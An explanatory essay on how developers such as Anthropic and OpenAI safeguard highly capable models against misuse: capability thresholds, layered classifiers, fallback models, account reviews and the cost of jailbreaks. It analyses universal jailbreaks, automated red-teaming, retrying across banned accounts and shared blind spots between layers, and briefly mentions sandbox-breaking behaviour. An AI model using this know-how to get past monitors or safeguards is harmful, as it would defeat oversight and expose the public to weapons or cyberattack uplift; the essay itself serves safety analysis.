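# What would count as safeguards robust enough to release a highly capable AI model

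## Why safeguards became a condition for release

A safeguard is any measure that keeps users from getting harmful help from an AI model. Developers train some safeguards into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and build others around it, such as programs that read a conversation and cut it off. Until 2025, the leading developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could argue that their models were too weak to matter much to someone planning a catastrophic attack. They no longer argue this about their strongest models. By the developers' own assessment, several models now available to the public would give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons if the safeguards were missing, so the case for letting everyone use them depends on the safeguards working.

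### What the models can do

In cybersecurity, the worrying skill is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that let an attacker in. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 vulnerabilities that were already public. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Rediscovering a flaw is some way short of an attack, but GPT-6 Astra, made by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, went further. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, then built working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it was the first model to receive OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating, "Critical".

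The evidence in biology is less clear. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2, teams used the model on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours on their own. Yet no team's report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of its ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results and interprets them as a modest improvement. He also doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a model that overcomes these weaknesses.

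Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm. The important factor in misuse is uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what they could get without it. A chatbot that recites the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin provides almost no uplift, because the formula is easy to find. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives this as an example of something the company's safeguards are not meant to stop.

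Uplift is hard to block because much of it is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Attackers and software maintainers, for example, look for the same flaws. According to Pogorelec, Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as the previous version in scans of the Firefox browser. If a developer removed a model's ability to find flaws altogether, Mozilla would lose it too.

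Developers decide when a model needs stronger safeguards by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further duties under the company's own policy. Anthropic currently has two for chemical and biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new kinds of weapon. OpenAI's levels are "High" and, above it, "Critical". The companies write these definitions, run most of the tests and make the final judgement themselves.

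A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which can be reused across a whole class of harmful requests. The biosecurity specialists whom Anthropic consulted described making biological weapons as long, skilled work that often fails and has one or more bottleneck steps. A model would contribute mainly by helping repeatedly over a long period, so a universal jailbreak would be much more useful to an attacker than a trick that produces one forbidden answer.

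Testers do not agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. In a companion report on its safeguards, Anthropic is most concerned about techniques that draw out detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) requires a technique that can reword any question automatically or with trivial effort, so that the model answers as well as it would without restrictions. A technique that worked on two questions in three could meet the first description but not the second. Readers therefore can't conclude much from "no universal jailbreak found" unless the tester says which kind they looked for.

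### Two ways to argue that a release is safe

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument succeeds. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched what a safety case might look like for the AI models of that time. In their sketch, the developer argues from inability, by naming the abilities that would make serious harm possible, testing for them, and showing that the model lacks them. For much more capable systems, they wrote, a developer could argue instead that effective safeguards are in place.

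These arguments fail in different ways. An inability argument concerns only the model. If it is sound, it doesn't matter who the users are or how cunning they might be, because there is nothing dangerous for them to extract. But it can fail if testing underestimates what the model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its results as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. This uncertainty can invalidate the argument when a model scores close to a threshold, but not when it scores far below.

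A developer who argues from safeguards concedes that the model has the dangerous ability and must rely on the safeguards to withstand people trying to get around them. According to Clymer and colleagues, once tests confirm that a model without safeguards gives meaningful uplift, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability, and has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable system. Attackers learn and share what works, and their number can grow after release. Evidence that the safeguards work at launch may therefore become outdated, while a sound finding of inability would hold unless someone made the model more capable.

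### From "it cannot" to "the safeguards hold"

In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over several months, smaller versions first, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. In 2025, by contrast, developers released models in full while no longer vouching that they were harmless.

Anthropic acted in May of that year. At the time, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a rulebook for catastrophic risks, matched models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Anthropic had released all earlier Claude models under level 2, or ASL-2, which guarded against misuse largely by training the model to refuse. ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below that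 threshold, but it was no longer sure about the successor, Claude Opus 4. The new model did clearly better on stand-in tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told the company that it behaved unlike any model they had tried before.

Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model needed them, although it had not concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. It kept testing and could remove the protections later. It also wanted practice with the new measures before a model clearly required them. The standard required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", but in practice Anthropic aimed for something narrower. The new classifiers, automated systems that read requests and answers and block harmful ones, at first covered only biological weapons, and the safeguards as a whole targeted universal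 jailbreaks. Anthropic said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and that it would have to keep repairing the system.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated "High" for biological risk. A model met OpenAI's threshold for "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this and was applying the safeguards for that rating as a precaution.

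Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models were dangerous, although neither had shown that they were. This seems right, since tests establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. But it also makes it harder to learn from the record whether the safeguards worked. If Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent could not have helped a novice build a weapon, even poor safeguards would have led to no harm, so a year without incident is weak evidence that the safeguards were good.

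In 2026 much of that doubt went away. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to its *System Card* (2026). Less than three months later it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic attributed the change to its safeguards, and told customers in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that without them the model's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage". The accompanying system card added that the model without safeguards could significantly help even well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in the month of its release, after a jailbreak prompted US export controls, and brought it back with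 a new classifier around 1 July, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). By September Anthropic judged outright that the next version had reached CB-1.

Anthropic now sells each such model under two names: Fable, which is available to everyone, and Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. The company writes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards are what "allows us to make it available to all users". OpenAI is in a similar position. Its GPT-6.2 models, on the market since 17 November 2026, are rated "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

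Even when a model needs safeguards for one capability level, developers still argue that it falls short of the next. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with safeguards meant for CB-1 and claimed, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2. In July 2026, OpenAI argued in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that its models stayed below "Critical" in cybersecurity because they could not carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target unaided. That position lasted about eight weeks, until GPT-6 Astra. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, OpenAI paused Astra when it triggered the company's safety protocols, then released it a month later. Such a quick change was to be expected, given how fast models' cyber skills had been improving. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these skills by how long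 a task would take a human expert, and looks for the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

### What safeguards include, and what they leave out

"Security alignment mechanism" is another name for a safeguard of this kind. The term covers more than training a model to refuse, although the word "alignment" can suggest that safeguards are only a matter of training. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes, scans that block unsafe answers in real time, and automated checks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. Restricting the most sensitive abilities to trusted users is also a safeguard.

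The biosecurity organisation SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that ran without the surrounding classifiers and rarely refused test requests about evading screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards consistently refused them. Both results were needed to see that the model's training had failed as a safeguard while the complete system still refused. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported the problem.

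Two related problems need different measures from misuse safeguards. One is theft of the model's weights, its numerical parameters, because a thief could run the model without the developer's classifiers. ASL-3 had a separate security half to address this, with more than 100 controls at Anthropic, and every argument about misuse safeguards relies on such controls working. The other problem is a model that causes harm without being directed to by a malicious user. Buhl and colleagues treat the claim that a system will not use its abilities to cause catastrophe as a separate line of argument, which needs different evidence. A developer who had solved both problems would still have to decide whether strangers could safely use the model.

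### What a developer would have to show

In practical terms, a developer has a model that it believes to be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a set of safeguards. What must it show before the public gets access? People who work on the question give five main answers:

- Breaking the safeguards must cost an attacker more time, skill and money than the model's help is worth.
- The developer must estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and show that it lies below a limit stated beforehand.
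- The safeguards are good enough if the release adds little to what people can already do with other available models.
- The most dangerous capabilities should go only to users whom the developer has vetted, however good the public safeguards are.
- Wide access protects more people than it endangers, because defenders put the same abilities to use, so safeguards should hinder large-scale abuse and otherwise stay out of the way.

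## How the layers of a safeguard system work

All five answers depend on what happens after someone types a dangerous request. Suppose a user asks GPT-5.6, the model family that OpenAI released in July 2026, to troubleshoot a failing experiment with a respiratory virus. This is a dual-use question, which a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask in the same words. OpenAI includes this in the help that its safeguards withhold from the general public, though vetted biologists can get some of it. Several mechanisms can keep the user from getting a useful answer. Some act within the conversation, while others need data from many conversations.

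### Refusals trained into the model

The innermost layer is the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on examples of biology requests, some drawn from real use and some invented around threat scenarios, so that it would decline or give a safe answer. The company measures this layer by grading the model's answers without the rest of the system. It judged 94.3% of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, safe on the most severe biology prompts and 91.1% on dual-use ones.

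These scores change from version to version. GPT-5.5 had done slightly better on both sets, at 95.8% and 92.6%, but it also refused harmless biology questions more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an account of the updated models, reports that the scores rose to 95.4% and 94.5% when OpenAI updated Sol for ChatGPT in August. These changes are small, and some may be noise. Still, the training that makes a model more helpful can also weaken its refusals, and a developer who relies on training alone has to accept that risk.

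Jailbreaks are a bigger problem for this layer. OpenAI later assembled prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. With no other safeguards running, Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts about high-risk biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The test is harsh because the attackers designed the prompts to beat models like Sol, but a real attacker would do the same. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained more heavily against jailbreaks, refused 97.3% of the same biology prompts.

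### A monitor in two stages

OpenAI runs a separate monitor that checks both what users ask and what the model writes. Fast classifiers first check only whether each conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The virus question does, so it goes to a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that takes a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. The safety reasoner matches the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk. For an ordinary user, troubleshooting help with a respiratory virus would be blocked.

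Using two stages saves money and time because the slower reasoner runs only on conversations that might need it. But the reasoner never receives the conversations that the topic classifiers miss. If the topic classifiers flagged 95% of harmful conversations and the reasoner recognised 95% of those, the whole monitor would catch about 90%. It therefore makes sense for the topic classifiers to flag too much. Identifying a conversation's topic is also easier than judging whether it is harmful. OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier on its larger models, and a flag from any of them triggers the reasoner.

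GPT-5.6 was also the first OpenAI release with activation classifiers. As a language model writes, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them tend to precede particular kinds of content. An activation classifier detects patterns associated with harmful answers. When it finds one, the system holds back the rest of the answer until a second check determines whether the text is dangerous. The answer then either resumes or ends. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because the patterns differ. It left them out of Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

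Looking inside the model is appealing because an attacker may find it easier to control the wording of a request than the activations it produces. But OpenAI gives no separate detection rate for the activation classifiers, so it's hard to know how much they add.

OpenAI does report the recall of the whole monitor, or the share of harmful cases that it flags, which was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It measured both on deliberately hard test sets of borderline or plausibly dangerous cases adapted from real traffic, conversations that its investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that had not yet appeared in use. The figures are not production rates, so the cybersecurity result does not imply that one in five attempts at misuse succeeds. A crude request for malware is probably easier to catch than most of the test cases.

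The figures could also overstate the monitor's performance, because the test cases were fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt after being blocked. One OpenAI test came a little closer to a real attack by asking red-teamers, people who try to defeat safeguards on a developer's behalf, to attempt six new tasks modelled on more advanced biological threats. The safeguards' early recall on their key prompts was 93.5%. None of these figures include the harmless conversations that the monitor blocks by mistake.

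Later models use the same design. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the same misuse monitor, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the GPT-5.6 safeguards unchanged. Astra also has a second monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions, rather than for misuse. GPT-6.2 evidently also keeps its classifiers separate from the model, since SecureBio tested it both with and without them.

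### What the user gets instead

Anthropic's classifiers do much the same job as OpenAI's monitor, but Anthropic usually handles flagged requests differently. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic told users that the classifiers covered three areas: offensive cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). In biology and chemistry, the company chose to flag most requests, dangerous or not. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered flagged requests instead of Fable, and users were notified of the switch, which Anthropic calls fallback.

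For requests that the classifiers catch and pass to a weaker model, Anthropic no longer needs to show that Fable would refuse. It needs to show only that the weaker model, with its own safeguards, won't give dangerous help, and it can argue this partly on the grounds that the model is less able to. Fallback also reduces the harm from wrongly flagged requests. A vaccine researcher with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, if a somewhat worse one, so Anthropic can set the classifiers to flag more requests than it could if each flag led to an outright refusal. OpenAI has taken a partial step in this direction by letting users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

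Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes an updated arrangement that now applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Biology and chemistry requests fall back to Opus 5, a newer model, while offensive cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user changes it back, in which case the original request may trigger the classifier again.

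Developers who build on Fable through Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. If the biology or distillation classifier stops a request before Fable has produced any output, Anthropic still charges for it. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, since an attacker who probes a classifier thousands of times has to pay for each blocked request. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before any output, apparently because the cybersecurity classifiers make more mistakes.

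A further safeguard restricts the use of Fable for building frontier AI models, including work on large-scale training infrastructure. At first, Anthropic did not tell users when this safeguard took effect. After complaints, it made the intervention visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Each notice gives attackers a clue about where the boundary lies. But when the intervention is hidden, legitimate users can't tell that their help is being restricted, so they can't report mistakes.

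### Patterns, accounts and stored conversations

A patient attacker might never send a message that looks dangerous by itself. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time can't detect this, so both companies also run automated reviews of activity over longer periods.

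At OpenAI, an account that crosses a set threshold goes to closer automated review, and sometimes to human staff. The company may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. It may also suggest that the user apply for trusted access, which would suit a virologist who keeps asking about respiratory viruses. Businesses that serve many people through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each person's requests, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

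OpenAI's case for the whole system relies heavily on this stage. Like Anthropic's biosecurity advisers, the company assumes that an attacker would need help many times, and it expects repeated refusals and bans to wear the attacker down. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an intermediate measure that OpenAI added with Astra, a second, more cautious refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher-risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses to give most of the dual-use cybersecurity help it would normally provide, and the monitor takes in more context for high-risk users.

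A developer needs records to review use over time. Many business customers used to have zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic ended this for Fable 5 when it released the model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company now keeps all prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic had seen attackers use credentials stolen from its business customers and said such cases were hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

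Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not let a supplier hold their confidential data, and Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model. OpenAI responded to the same demand in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safeguards for zero-retention customers assess each interaction separately. Under the planned replacement, conversations stay on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns and send OpenAI the type and severity of any problem, but not the text. Anthropic announced a similar system two weeks later, to be phased in from autumn 2026.

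In the meantime, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models for their own internal business without data retention. Its real-time classifiers still cover this traffic, but the company can't review conversations it hasn't kept. These customers are established organisations, which lowers the risk. However, an intruder with stolen credentials would look like one of them, and Anthropic cited this threat as one of its reasons for keeping data.

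### How a written list becomes a classifier

The usual way to train a classifier would require thousands of real examples of people seeking help with biological weapons. Such examples are rare, and nobody wants to collect the answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a way around this that starts with a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. For instance, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is forbidden. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the document that sets out Claude's character.)

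A language model then wrote large numbers of requests and answers to fit each entry on the list. The researchers varied these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise disguised harmful content. They also added harmless requests to limit false alarms. They trained two classifiers on this material, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. The answer classifier updates its estimate of whether the answer is harmful with each new fragment of text, so it can stop an answer partway through.

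The list makes the system quick to change. If a new threat appears, the developer can add an entry, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without changing the main model. In June 2026, Anthropic trained an improved classifier within about two weeks of the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's withdrawal.

The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reduced both in a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The new system checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some harmful answers look harmless out of context. Checking all traffic this way would take a lot of computation, so a small classifier that uses the model's activations screens everything first and passes on only what looks suspicious. The system used one-fortieth of the computation needed for full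 checks on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.6 has a similar structure, with a first screen that takes little computation, a second check that takes much more, and some use of activations.

The 0.05% figure does not apply to Fable 5. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones, but they are much broader, and the company said at launch only that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The method can produce a classifier that is accurate for a given list and takes little compute, but how many legitimate users it obstructs depends mostly on what the developer puts on the list.

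### Why layers must fail independently

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that none of its safeguards gives perfect protection alone, but argues that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Engineers call this approach defence in depth. Whether it works depends on how often the layers fail in the same cases.

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. The share that gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if all three layers miss the same requests, 10% get through, and two of the layers add no protection.

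Even a small overlap in what the layers miss lets many more harmful requests through. If 2% of harmful requests fall into a blind spot that all three layers share, and the remaining misses are independent, each layer still misses 10% in total. But about 2.05% of requests now get through all three, roughly twenty times the 0.1% that would if all misses were independent. Nearly all of them pass through the blind spot, so improving the layers elsewhere would hardly help. The calculation also assumes that requests arrive at random, whereas attackers search for the blind spot and keep using it once they find it.

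OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 give some idea of how much real checks overlap. The company reports its monitor's recall overall, for prompts, and for answers. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. Presumably a case counts as caught if either check flags it. OpenAI does not specify whether it ran both checks on the same cases. If it did, the miss rates compare as follows.

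| Share of harmful test cases missed | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| By the check on prompts | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| By the check on answers | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| By both, if their misses were independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| By the whole monitor, as reported | 5.2% | 19.4% |

On this reading, the monitor misses about four times as many cases as it would if the two checks failed independently. In cybersecurity, checking the prompts as well as the answers lowers the miss rate by less than one percentage point. This is unsurprising, since both checks are part of the same monitor and apply the same policy. The number of checks in a system is therefore a poor guide to its strength.

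Developers try to make the larger layers more independent of each other. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers and from the reviews that come later, in its words, "to decorrelate our safeguards". The layers also use different evidence: the reasoner uses text, the activation classifiers use the model's internal numbers, and account reviews use behaviour over time. A phrasing that gets past one layer therefore won't necessarily get past the others.

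Training the layers separately can't remove a blind spot that comes from a common source, though. If the company's policy omits some route to a weapon, the refusal training, the classifiers and the reasoner are all likely to miss it. A skilled attacker can also look for one technique that defeats several layers together. AISI's testers, who had more inside information than an ordinary attacker, found universal jailbreaks of this sort for GPT-5.6 in cybersecurity. Reviews across conversations have the best chance of catching what the real-time layers all miss, because they can detect persistence and odd patterns of use even when each answer looked acceptable. Letting customers use a model with no data retention removes much of that protection, so the exception weakens the system more than the loss of one layer among many would suggest.

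## The view that breaking safeguards must cost too much

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly claims that its safeguards are unbreakable. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. Its goal was to make any that remained "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before attackers used them widely. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, a post that introduced the GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, described a similar aim of making forbidden hacking work "more difficult, uncertain, and detectable".

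Makers of safes work to the same kind of standard. In the United States, a safe rated TL-15 has a door that withstands 15 minutes of work with common tools. The door only needs to hold long enough for a guard to respond to an alarm.

Making safeguards harder to break can limit misuse in two ways. Attackers may give up because breaking in takes more time and money than the model's help is worth to them. Or they may persist, but take so long and leave so many traces that the developer notices and closes the gap. A developer relying on deterrence needs to know how much attackers would gain, while one relying on delay needs to know how quickly it would notice them. Anthropic's stated goal concerns delay, so it depends heavily on monitoring. OpenAI appeals to both deterrence and delay.

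### OpenAI's argument for GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave the fuller account of its reasoning when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Its reasoning on cybersecurity started from three possible catastrophes: a break-in to industrial control systems, an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, and an intrusion into international banking that costs billions of dollars. OpenAI judged that limited skill, staff time, equipment and money currently hold back the groups that might attempt these, such as mid-tier states, cyberterrorists and criminal gangs. GPT-5.6 was much better than earlier models at long searches for flaws in weakly defended systems, but OpenAI thought this did not necessarily remove the obstacles to attacking well-defended ones.

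The argument from there has four steps:

1. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and the safeguards put barriers along the whole chain.
2. In cybersecurity, help that makes a real difference takes dozens to hundreds of turns, each of them one round of input and response.
3. If an attacker needs a separate jailbreak for every turn, the model performs worse and the attacker's cost "increases exponentially".
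4. The main danger is therefore a universal jailbreak, which works on turn after turn. Some probably exist for any model, so the safeguards must make them take considerable time and effort to find.

OpenAI applies a looser version of the argument to biology. It assumes that an attacker would need help many times, so it is less worried about one answer getting past one layer of safeguards. It calls this assumption a hypothesis and does not say that the cost rises exponentially.

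Mowshowitz, commenting on the GPT-5.6 launch, found the reasoning plausible. He wrote that knowing about a flaw is only part of an attack, so an attacker still has to do much of the work if the safeguards stop people from combining the parts. He guessed that the layered defence was robust in practice "for now", but thought that someone who cared enough could jailbreak the model itself without the classifiers in place.

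OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk" of severe harm. The public account summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group used that report in making its recommendation, and the company then judged the safeguards sufficient for general release. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject such recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

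The published reasons cover the threat model, the layers, the monitor's recall, the attempts to break the system, the handling of suspicious accounts and the restricted access to the most sensitive capabilities. They don't estimate what a successful attack would cost. An outsider can therefore check whether the argument makes sense, but not whether the safeguards are as strong as it requires.

### What a hundred turns cost

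Whether the cost rises exponentially depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose an attack takes 100 turns and each turn has a 0.9 probability of getting past the safeguards. If a single refusal permanently ends the attempt, the attacker's chance of finishing is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. For an attack of 200 turns, it falls below one in a billion.

If the attacker can retry a refused turn, each turn takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so a 100-turn attack takes about 111 tries and a 200-turn attack takes about 222. The number of tries now grows in proportion to the length of the attack, and the safeguards increase that number by only about 11%.

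Bans fall between these cases. If the developer bans an account the first time the model refuses one of its requests, the attacker could open another and carry on from the same point. This is realistic in cybersecurity, because the attacker can keep any code and notes the model has already produced. The attacker would meet about 11 refusals along the way, so the outcome depends on how many accounts they can get.

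| Accounts the attacker can use up | Chance of completing 100 turns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 99% |

Even the table favors the developer, because it assumes a ban at the first refusal. No company can do that, since virologists and security engineers trigger refusals too. If the ban comes only at the tenth refusal, an attacker with two accounts has the same 99% chance as one with 20 accounts in the table.

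So bans make a long attack exponentially hard only if they keep the attacker from coming back. A developer has to make new accounts difficult to obtain, or recognise when a new account belongs to someone it banned. Better classifiers also help. If each turn got through with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9, the attacker would meet about 100 refusals, rather than 11, while getting the 100 turns through, and each refusal gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

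The calculation treats all turns alike, but turns in real attacks differ. If the safeguards always refuse one indispensable step, retrying it doesn't help, and the defence is much stronger than the averages suggest. But many turns in a hacking session look harmless, and an attacker might do the suspicious ones by hand or with another model. Far fewer than 100 turns would then have to get past the safeguards.

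Both companies run tests in which the attacker can try repeatedly. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 turns on each short hacking task and let it backtrack or start over whenever the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. At launch, the company had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex, realistic tasks.

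OpenAI tests its models, without the surrounding classifiers, against attackers that adapt over several turns. A model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If a model withstood each attempt 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, it would withstand all of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. Because an attacker needs to succeed only once, a model that refuses most attacks can still give unsafe help to someone who keeps trying, unless something outside the model limits the number of attempts.

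### When one jailbreak works on every turn

A universal jailbreak raises the attacker's chance of getting through each turn to nearly 1. The attacker then meets few refusals, so the threat of a ban for repeated refusals hardly matters. Requiring the attacker to succeed on many turns adds almost no protection, and the developer has to rely on the jailbreak being hard to find or on detecting the attacker some other way.

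OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips, a common AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of tasks, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak itself would leave an attacker with almost all of the model's performance on these tasks.

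When OpenAI first tested the same attack against its safeguards, the success rate fell from 83% to 10.0%. This gives the chain argument some support, because each task involved hundreds of actions. If a task took 200 actions and one block ended it, safeguards that stopped only about 1% of actions would reduce success by roughly that much.

After further repairs, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. But that figure covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI already knew about. AISI's testers, who had inside information, kept finding other cybersecurity jailbreaks, often within hours. So the situation that OpenAI identified as the main danger was a practical possibility for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's case depends on ordinary attackers taking much longer than AISI did, and on account reviews catching those who succeed.

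Anthropic also limits what attackers gain from easy attacks. It deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. It describes a jailbreak as "minor" if it gets only into this band, where the help the attacker receives was unlikely to be dangerous anyway. "Narrow harmful" jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, are more serious, and universal jailbreaks are more serious still. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor.

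The cost standard concerns what an attacker spends to get useful help, and getting past a classifier is only a means to that. Counting successful jailbreaks without recording what each one unlocked can make a system look weaker than it is. It can also make the system look stronger, because a universal jailbreak counts the same as a minor one.

### Shared jailbreaks and wealthy attackers

A jailbreak is information, so it costs little to copy. If finding one costs $100,000 and a thousand people use it, the cost is $100 per person. A developer that measures only the cost of discovery will badly overestimate what most attackers pay.

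The usual reply is that the more people use a shared jailbreak, the more likely the developer is to notice it and fix the system. Attackers must therefore either keep a jailbreak secret and pay its full cost themselves, or share it and shorten the time it works. Anthropic accounts for this in its proposal for rating jailbreaks, which includes how easily someone could obtain the technique.

This reply works well for ordinary cybercrime, where the damage grows with the number of attackers and victims. It is much weaker against a small group that keeps its jailbreak secret and needs to succeed only once. One successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, so preventing use "at scale" would not be enough. The developer has to hope that building the weapon takes months of repeated help, and that its reviews allow it to notice the pattern in that time.

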